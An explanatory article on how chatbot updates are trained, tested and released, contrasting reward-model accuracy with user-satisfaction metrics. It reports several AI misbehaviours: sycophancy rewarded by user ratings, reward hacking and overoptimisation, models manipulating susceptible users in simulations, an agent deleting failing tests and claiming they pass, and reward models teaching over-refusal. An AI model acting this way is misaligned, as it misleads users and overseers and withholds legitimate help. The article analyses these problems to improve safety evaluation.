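# Where to place safety evaluation relative to user satisfaction metrics in a deployed language model

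## How a chatbot update is trained, tested and released

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbot companies keep replacing these models. OpenAI, for example, updated the model behind ChatGPT's everyday conversations in May, June and August 2026. Users may notice little more than a change of tone, but every replacement comes out of new training, which can remove good behaviors as well as add them.

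Engineers call the model that writes the answers the policy, to distinguish it from models that only score answers. The policy now in service is the incumbent, and the version that may replace it is the candidate. A company measures a candidate many times before releasing it to all users. It uses some of those measurements to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and others to decide which candidate, if any, goes forward.

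OpenAI published a full description of the sequence in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model. The description names the stages but gives few numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for an experiment on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

### Training the candidate

Work starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text of every kind but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers show it prompts paired with ideal responses, which at OpenAI come from human writers or existing models. Training measures the probability the model gives to each successive word of the ideal response and adjusts the weights to raise it. Whoever wrote or selected the examples decides what counts as ideal. If some examples politely decline a dangerous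 request, the model learns its first safety behaviour, meaning something it should do to avoid harm whether or not the user likes it.

Example answers have limits as training data because it is much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as one of the main reasons developers collect preferences. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. Developers also want the responses to come from the model family being trained, since each family has its own patterns of writing. Annotators follow long written instructions that set priorities and cover corner cases, so their choices partly reflect the company's view of a good answer.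 The choices are also only relative, so when both responses are harmful, one is still marked as better.

Users are the other source of preferences. A chatbot may show two answers side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, this data may be used for training or only to compare models. Users judge answers to their own questions and have no instructions to follow. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, because that person may favour sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth. A company can assign the two roles to different paid annotators, but in a live product the same person nearly always does both.

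People cannot judge every response that training will produce, so engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. When the data consists of pairs, engineers train it to score the preferred response higher than the other. They then test it on pairs held out of its training and measure its accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks the same way people did. If the accuracy is poor, they revise the data or try a different reward model before changing the policy.

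A company can have several reward models, each standing in for a different group of judges. Han and colleagues used three:

- A helpfulness model learned from annotators' choices between pairs of responses.
- A safety model learned from pairs in which expert annotators had looked for safety violations.
- A third model estimated the probability that a user would attach a heart emoji to a response. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, so the team assembled a million examples in which hearts made up a tenth.

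The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The whole procedure, from collecting preferences to training the reward model and updating the policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI describes combining signals at this stage for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers use their judgement to choose the mixture, which shapes the resulting model.

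In the Meta experiment, the chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one over roughly 10,000 steps. Han and colleagues trained three candidates, all with a weighting of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The candidates differed only in the weighting of the heart model, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. When the heart model's weighting is 0.3, safety's share of the total falls from 30% to about 23%, although its own weighting is unchanged. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored responses to adversarial prompts, while the heart model scored responses to prompts from the live product. A response to a risky request among the live-product prompts would therefore be rewarded only for predicted hearts.

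One more term enters the calculation. A reward model is dependable only on text that resembles what it learned from, and a policy under strong pressure to score well can drift into strange responses that the reward model overrates. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning and charge the new policy for moving away from it. In the usual form, the quantity that training tries to raise is

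reward − β × log(probability of the response under the new policy ÷ its probability under the frozen copy).

The average of the logarithm over the new policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so engineers call this term a KL penalty. The coefficient β sets its strength. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The answer's reward must then be about 0.23 higher than that of the old policy's usual answers to justify the shift.

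The penalty limits safety losses only indirectly. It measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, so a shift towards clearer explanations is penalised as much as an equally large shift away from refusing dangerous requests. The frozen copy also need not be the deployed model. Han and colleagues started from a general instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models. A candidate can stay close to such a starting point and still differ from the model people are using.

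### Testing and releasing it

Training usually produces several candidate models, or many small changes that the company combines into one model. After that, the weights stay fixed unless the company trains again.

Offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI runs such tests for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Developers can check mathematics answers against an answer key, but another language model often grades open-ended answers using written criteria, so the grades still indirectly reflect the developers' judgement. The prompts can also come from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations from the live product, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labelled the results for safety-relevant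 behaviour.

A reward model can also serve as an offline test. Han and colleagues used their heart model to score the responses that ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot gave to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions it had produced among real users. A company can use such a model to guess how popular a candidate will be before anyone has tried it.

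Safety evaluations work in the same way, with prompts about weapons, self-harm or extremism, but some are blocking, which means that a failure stops the release whatever the other results are. In 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might try to cause. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for an October 2026 update, has new headings for deceiving users and obeying restrictions alongside older ones for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, but a test can have a heading in the report without being blocking.

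The August 2026 update, for example, was meant to give people shorter, more direct answers with fewer factual errors, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares the new model with the incumbent, both without the outer filters used in the product. In most categories of forbidden content, the two showed no statistically significant difference. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, however, 96.7% of the incumbent's replies stayed within policy, compared with 90.1% of the new model's, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI built these conversations to be hard, so the figures compare how the two models handle difficult cases and do not describe ordinary use.

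People also try the candidate by hand. At OpenAI, experienced staff who know the intended behaviour talk with each new model at length, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". For its most advanced models and for risky new products, it also brings in red teams to attack the model. Hands-on testers can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, but their findings are descriptions and impressions, which are hard to compare with a percentage.

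The next step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the candidate model and the rest keep the current one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the model. OpenAI runs its safety checks before the test because the participants are real users. During the test, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It uses this evidence from users both to choose a candidate and to decide whether to release it.

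An A/B test needs many conversations to detect anything rare. Han and colleagues gave each of their three models at least a million prompts. By their figures, the model trained with a heart weighting of 0 received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts and the one with the middle weighting about 1,097, a difference that is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. A harmful reply that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would appear about ten times per million. No ordinary test could distinguish a model that gives ten such replies from one that gives thirteen, even if someone found and counted every case.

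Someone must then decide whether to release the update. For capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who is responsible. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its review of a model's general conduct had been less formal.

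OpenAI released the August update despite the self-harm result. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm when it tested the model on live users, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the offline and online results disagreed. It did not say how many conversations the online finding was based on, which matters a good deal because conversations about self-harm are rare in ordinary use.

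Release has also become more gradual. Before OpenAI's own staff could use GPT-6 Astra, a later and more powerful model, it had to pass what the company describes as a blocking alignment evaluation, a check that the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides the company's precautions among research, internal deployment and external deployment, all stages at which a model can do damage and a company can stop it.

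After the new model replaces the old one, the company monitors user ratings, complaints and automatic checks on live conversations. If it finds a problem, it can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) or restore the old model. Restoring the old model took OpenAI about a day in April 2025. The company also uses what it learns in the training data and tests for the next update.

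### One number, three uses

Developers can use a measurement as a training signal that changes the weights, as a basis for choosing between finished candidates, or as a condition that a candidate must meet before release. These uses optimize for the measurement to very different degrees. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards a higher score over thousands of steps, and will exploit any gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. Picking the best of three finished candidates exploits such a gap far less, and a release condition hardly does so, provided that nobody keeps retraining until the candidate passes.

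OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. It counted thumbs again in the A/B test, and gave test users' favourable response as its reason for launching. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, including some that are wrong, training on thumbs makes the model more agreeable. The A/B test then records more thumbs-up, and a release rule that depends on user approval lets the candidate through. All three stages rely on the same user judgement, so none of them can reveal a flaw in it. Han and colleagues propose using their heart model as a release check as well as a reward, but only together with separate checks on safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness, because by itself it would mostly reward a positive tone.

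Safety measurements can serve the same three roles and can have the same problem. A safety reward model changes the policy's behavior, but if the release test uses that same model or the same prompts, a good result may show only that training raised that score. Adding a safety score at every stage therefore doesn't solve the problem unless developers keep some of the tests out of training.

A company that wants its chatbot to be both popular and safe has to decide whether to measure safety in the training rewards, when choosing between candidate models, as a condition of release, or at more than one of these points. It also has to decide, preferably before the results come in, what to do if users prefer the candidate but the current model does better on the safety tests.

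## What reward-model accuracy measures

A reward model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with people on pairs of responses that it has not seen in training. If r is the reward model's score, x the prompt, y⁺ the response that people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected, then

accuracy = (number of pairs in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) ÷ (total number of pairs).

Random scoring would give 50% accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree. If seven in ten people prefer answer A to answer B and the test set records one person's choice, the best a reward model can do on such pairs is 70%, by always ranking A first. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum for some older test sets at between 60% and 70% for this reason. An accuracy of 68% would be excellent on those sets but poor on pairs in which one answer contains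 a verified mistake.

### From scores to probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Training also uses the size of the gap, by means of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person will prefer response 1 to response 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

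Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives 2.0 to a clear set of instructions and 0.5 to a vague one. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer the clear answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or about 82%. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. Here it is 0.20 if they chose the clear answer and 1.70 if they chose the vague one. Accuracy counts only whether the preferred answer scored higher, so a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.01, or a predicted probability of 50.25%, counts as much as one with a gap of 1.5.

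Adding five to both scores would leave the probability unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that a response is safe.

### What an average hides

A test set might contain 10,000 pairs, of which 200 have a refusal as the right answer. If a reward model ranks 95% of the other 9,800 pairs correctly (9,310) but only 30% of the 200 (60), its overall accuracy is 93.7%. That is 1.3 points below the 95% it would have scored if it had done as well on refusals as on everything else. An engineer who saw only the total might attribute the difference to slightly harder questions.

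On these 200 pairs, the reward model does much worse than chance. In 140 of them, it gives the higher score to a response that complies with a request the policy should decline. If the policy writes both compliant responses and refusals during training, reinforcement learning will usually push it towards complying.

Engineers therefore need to score safety pairs separately. Two hundred pairs are enough to expose a failure this large, since the margin of error around 30% is about six points either way. Distinguishing a reward model that gets 95% of refusals right from one that gets 97% would take many more pairs.

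Safety accuracy should also be reported separately for requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. Lambert and colleagues found that one public reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the refusal higher on only 18% of dangerous requests, but scored the answer higher on 94.8% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault, with 93% accuracy on the dangerous requests and only 41.6% on the harmless ones, so training on its scores could teach over-refusal. Their overall safety scores, 54.3 and 76.3, don't show which model was too permissive and which too cautious. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) also separates prompts that a model should answer, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, from prompts that it should refuse.

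### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used successor to these tests. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have already trained on them.

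In five of the subjects, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The sixth subject has questions with several right answers. Its scoring rule requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one, and also gives a model credit for keeping the right answers' scores from differing too much. The final score is a plain average of the six subject scores, so 160 prompts about precise instructions count as much as 450 about safety.

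Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new prompts are harder, but some of the drop comes from requiring a model to score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that beats any one wrong response 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned the same benchmark back into pairs, and most of the models it tested scored around 90%. A RewardBench 2 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

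For the safety part, Malik and colleagues adapted prompts from an earlier collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. They left out categories on which developers disagree, such as requests that treat the model as human. GPT-4o judged the responses against written criteria, and the researchers checked half of the examples by hand. Most recent models correctly declined, so the researchers had to get many of the wrong answers by using weaker models or system prompts that overrode a model's refusals.

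In every safety item, the correct response declines at least part of the request and the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would apparently get every safety item right, so a company using this benchmark would still need a test for over-refusal.

The averages hide differences here too. Two reward models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 76.5 and 76.1 overall but 96.4 and 88.4 on safety, so the second made more than three times as many safety errors.

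### From accuracy to a trained policy

A company tests a reward model to try to predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the company uses the scores.

The gap between a reward model's accuracy and its performance in use is narrowest in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N answers, the reward model picks one, and the policy's weights stay fixed. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the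 tests measured refusals, so the correlation doesn't show whether reward models with high safety scores choose safer answers.

The team also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The starting policy, from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 family, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models built from Tulu 3 and trained on similar prompts raised that average to about 60, whether they had scored 50 or 69 on RewardBench 2. Only very bad reward models stood out, such as one that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

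The highest-scoring reward model of the 17, at 72.9, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the policy trained with it reached only 54.5. A Tulu-based reward model that scored just 49.8 took the policy to 60.2. In best-of-16 sampling, the Llama-based model did much better than the Tulu-based one. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same trained model. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both start from the same pretrained Llama, so sharing a pretrained base may not be enough. The evidence comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy, though the gap persisted when the team changed the KL penalty. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

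The effect of accuracy is hard to isolate because public reward models differ in many other ways. To get around this, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built an artificial setting in which they knew the true standard of quality. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the "golden" standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairings.

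For each pairing, they compared a policy optimised for the copy with one optimised directly for the golden model. If optimising directly raised the golden score by 2.0 and optimising for the copy raised it by 1.2, the copy delivered 60% of the possible gain. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh given those figures. A more troubling result is that reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. They also ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the policies could exploit reward-model errors more than they could in normal practice.

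The choice of test pairs made a difference as well:

- For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the pairs set a very good response against a middling one. For best-of-N, middling against poor worked better. The researchers' explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so errors at the top matter more.
- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. The advantage largely disappeared when the number of human comparisons was held constant.
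- Rewriting test prompts so that they differed from the ones used in training weakened the correlation for PPO.
- Under PPO, accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.53 with the policy's quality on safety prompts, against 0.33 for accuracy on mathematics. A safety slice is therefore worth having, but it is only a moderate predictor even in an artificial world.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for proxy tasks that would predict the result of a full training run but be less expensive. They used each of nine reward models to select better and worse responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of selections. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of response pairs without generating new responses during training. They then put the trained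 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

Plain accuracy on earlier visitors' choices predicted those votes better than any other measure the team tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Another argument for slices is that, when the team combined results from different kinds of prompt, a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted its policy's success better than its average did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any area.

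However, the study covered only nine reward models, and the outcome it measured was popularity. Frick and colleagues also removed harmful conversations from both the test pairs and the training prompts. Their result supports using accuracy to predict what visitors will like, but it has almost no bearing on refusals.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models to train four small language models and treated another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy they had designed to predict improvement better.

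Their mathematical analysis suggests why. An overrated response does little damage if its score is still below the policy's current average, because training generally won't make it more likely. It also does little damage, at least in a short training run, if the policy almost never writes it. The same reasoning applies to the 30% accuracy on refusals in the example above. Training has few bad responses to reinforce if the starting policy practically never complies with dangerous requests, but many if it complies once in twenty attempts.

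Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

The reward model behind the collapse often made correct choices for bad reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40% for the other reward model. In the researchers' example, a model picks the more sympathetic reply to an upset user because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points. Two reward models can't establish a general rule, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded how well the models' explanations matched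 them. Even so, accuracy could not have detected this problem.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues built such a model by keeping the ranking perfect but moving the scores close together. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out, because reinforcement learning depends on score differences between the responses the policy is likely to write.

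### Overoptimisation

A test set contains responses collected earlier, whereas training keeps producing new ones and reinforces those the reward model scores highly, whether they are good or just overrated. Training therefore in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes as well as for better answers.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward keeps rising but real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard treatment of the problem. Wen and colleagues followed such earlier work in using one reward model as the ground truth for another.

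A rare error that barely lowers a reward model's accuracy can still determine most of its choices. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quirk that earns it an undeserved top score. On a test set of pairs, the quirk would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the best, it picks a quirky one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it picks a quirky one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning compounds the problem by making the winning kind of response more common in the next round.

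Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. When the two have equal spread, the reward model is 75% accurate, and only half of the apparent gain from choosing high-scoring responses is real. Under these assumptions, stricter selection still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. In some of their best-of-N experiments, however, the golden score fell as selection became stricter. Pairings with similar accuracy differed in this respect, which suggests that the errors had a pattern that selection could exploit.

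*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by encouraging longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. In its experiments, a reward model's resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

Even before reinforcement learning begins, a policy's responses may differ from those its reward model was trained on. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model only on an existing collection of responses. It was 76.2% accurate on responses of that kind, but only 58.7% accurate on responses from the policy it would be used to train. Reward models like this one were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

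Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from taking the test responses from the policy itself. Their ten reward models were all trained on the same responses and differed only in how many labels were wrong, whereas Razin and colleagues varied the responses. A company that reuses a reward model trained on an older chatbot's answers is closer to the situation Razin and colleagues tested, so it has reason to collect fresh pairs from the current policy.

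### What the number is good for

Accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels on a set of response pairs. It can reveal that a reward model has learned badly, and it is a sensible way to compare two versions built on the same base model and tested on the same pairs. Preferably, the pairs are recent and include safety examples where refusing is the better response as well as ones where answering is.

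A reward model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the labels, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose the 200 refusal pairs in the earlier example had come from users who disliked being refused and so marked the harmful answer as better. The same reward model, with the same scores, would agree with the labels on 140 of those pairs instead of 60, and its overall accuracy would rise from 93.7% to 94.5%. Similarly, Meta's model of heart reactions could predict hearts perfectly and still be no guide to safety.

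*WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations and added a separate language model to check whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Someone has to define "harmful" for such a check, because the reward model's agreement with users doesn't provide a definition.

Reward-model accuracy does not measure the behavior of the policy, which is the model users talk to. Razin and colleagues found that the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. A thumbs-up rate at least comes from people's responses to the policy itself. To find out whether the policy still refuses dangerous requests, a company has to give it some and read the replies.

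## What satisfaction metrics measure, and how they differ from accuracy

A satisfaction metric records how people respond to a chatbot they are using. Some metrics come from opinions that users give by pressing a button or answering a question. Others come from logs of what all users do, such as how long they stay and whether they come back. Both kinds are called user satisfaction, although a person can come back after an answer they disliked or leave for good after one they loved.

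A single metric can have two definitions. If 10,000 responses receive 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rate is 0.6% of responses but 60% of ratings. If a new version leads twice as many people to rate, with the same mix of opinions, the share of responses doubles to 1.2% while the share of ratings stays at 60%.

### The main metrics

Thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to give them, usually soon after reading the answer, and few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), on a coding chatbot at Google, counted thumbs on about 200 exchanges, or 0.6% of the total. Visitors to a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public rated about 7% of exchanges, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), about a third of those who explained why they had never sent feedback did not know they could, and about a quarter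 lacked the time or interest. Thumbs ratings also don't include a reason unless the company asks for one.

Emoji reactions work the same way but express a feeling more than a judgement. Meta's users give hearts mainly in emotional conversations and when saying goodbye, so even a sound, useful answer about tax is unlikely to get one.

With side-by-side choices, the company decides how often to ask users which of two answers they prefer. It can ask a random sample, though some users will skip the question or click anything to get on with their work. Users choose before they have used either answer. The result is a preference between two texts, and an error that both contain would not show up in it.

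The company can measure session length without asking users for anything, because its servers log every conversation. The figure is available as soon as the session ends, but it is hard to interpret. Someone may stay for forty minutes because the chatbot is teaching them algebra, or because it keeps failing to fix the same bug.

Return rates also cover all users. A company can measure the share of users who come back the next day, week or month, but it has to wait that long for the result. By then a regular user may have read hundreds of responses, so the figure does not show which of them influenced the decision to return. People also return because their employer pays for the product or because their old conversations are stored there.

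Surveys can cover things that feedback buttons don't, such as whether last week's advice worked. Their weakness is that people choose whether to answer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a survey in which OpenAI showed some users of ChatGPT's voice mode an 11-question pop-up and received 4,076 responses. Voice mode had at first been available only on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on the website, so the survey could not reach people who never used the site.

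### Where the bias comes from

A low response rate would do little harm if raters were a random sample. Suppose instead that readers are satisfied with 90% of answers and rate 1% of those, but are disappointed by the other 10% and rate 5% of those. Out of 10,000 answers, 90 would get a thumbs-up and 50 a thumbs-down, so the approval rate would be 64% even though 90% of answers satisfied their readers.

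In an A/B test, this bias cancels out as long as both versions draw ratings from the same sort of people, but it returns if the new version changes who rates. A friendlier tone might lead satisfied readers to rate 2% of answers instead of 1%, which would raise approval to 78% without improving the answers. Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rating data.

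Users also rate conversations before they know how things turn out. Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used a language model to examine more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions. For each of the three, conversations with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

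In conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, ratings were well below average if users had acted on advice or accepted a judgement that didn't fit their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude wrote. If users had taken on a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still held it. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and some may simply be generous raters. But the pattern held across every subject area they checked, so the topics alone probably don't explain it.

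A controlled trial gives firmer evidence on timing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one of Meta's Llama models into five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any point.

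The warm versions were still ahead at the end, so a one-day test would have produced the same winner as a month-long one. But it would have overstated their lead almost threefold, which matters if the company has to weigh that lead against a loss elsewhere.

Many faults are invisible to the person rating the reply. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can judge only whether the reply sounds right. Paid workers who reviewed the likes that visitors gave BlenderBot 3 disagreed with 30% of them. The problem is worse with agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or booking travel. A user who reads "all tests pass" may give a thumbs-up without knowing that the agent deleted the failing tests.

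A response may harm people who never see it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that tended to endorse whatever they had done. That half rated the answers 9% higher in quality than the other half did and were more willing to use the chatbot again, but were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers measured intentions, and for ethical reasons chose fairly minor disputes, so the effect on real quarrels is uncertain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, reported the same drop in willingness across three experiments with 2,405 people. The friend or relative on the other side of the dispute could not rate the chatbot's answers. Neither could the victim of a fraud that a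 chatbot helped to plan, while the fraudster might well be pleased with the help and would probably give a refusal a low rating.

An average satisfaction score can also hide bad treatment of a minority of users. In simulations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible and to behave properly with the rest.

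### Accuracy and satisfaction compared

Reward-model accuracy and satisfaction are easy to confuse because both start from human preferences and both often appear as percentages. They describe different models.

| | Reward-model accuracy | Satisfaction metric |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | The reward model's agreement with people's choices | Users' reactions to the policy and the product around it |
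| Unit | Share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks as people did | Ratings per response, share preferring one version, minutes, or share of users returning |
| Population | The annotators or users who labelled the pairs | Users who choose to respond, or all users for session length and return visits |
| Moment | Before release, on stored responses | From seconds to months after a live response |
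| Dependence on the deployed policy | None, while the reward model and test pairs stay the same | Direct: a new policy can change it overnight |
| Typical failure | High accuracy on old pairs, poor scoring of the new policy's responses | A rise caused by answers that please people and mislead or harm someone |

A slow server or a redesigned button can also change user satisfaction even when the model stays the same. This is one reason to run the current model and the candidate side by side instead of comparing this month's satisfaction with last month's.

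### Four combinations

Suppose a company uses a reward model to train a candidate language model, then tries the candidate on users. The reward model may be accurate or inaccurate on its test pairs, and user satisfaction may rise or fall.

An accurate reward model and rising satisfaction together suggest success, but how strongly depends on who labelled the pairs. If expert annotators did, the agreement carries some weight because two groups with different instructions and interests have both approved. If the labels were themselves user ratings, the agreement adds less because both measures essentially reflect the opinions of the same people. Neither result shows how the candidate handles dangerous requests.

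Satisfaction may fall even though the reward model is accurate. Overoptimisation may have pushed the policy towards odd responses, or annotators may have wanted thorough answers where users want short ones. The candidate model may also have improved in a way that people dislike, for instance by no longer agreeing with users who believe that their neighbours are spying on them. In the first two cases the model needs more work, but the third is a reason to release it. The overall figure is the same in all three cases, so the company has to break it down by type of conversation and read examples.

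User satisfaction can also rise when the reward model is inaccurate. The improvement may come from another part of training, such as better example answers, or from the reward model's mistakes. For example, a reward model that underrates refusals disagrees with expert labels, but a policy trained with it could become more popular because it refuses less often. A team that looked only at the A/B test would see no reason to investigate, so poor accuracy on the safety slice should prompt a direct test of the policy even when satisfaction rises.

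Finally, if the reward model is inaccurate and satisfaction drops, hardly anyone will want to release the candidate. The team should still run the safety tests, because low satisfaction doesn't show that a model is safe. A model can irritate people with needless refusals and still give dangerous instructions to anyone who rephrases the request.

### When accuracy makes things worse

The hardest of these cases is an accurate reward model trained on users' ratings, because a more accurate model reproduces the errors in those ratings more closely.

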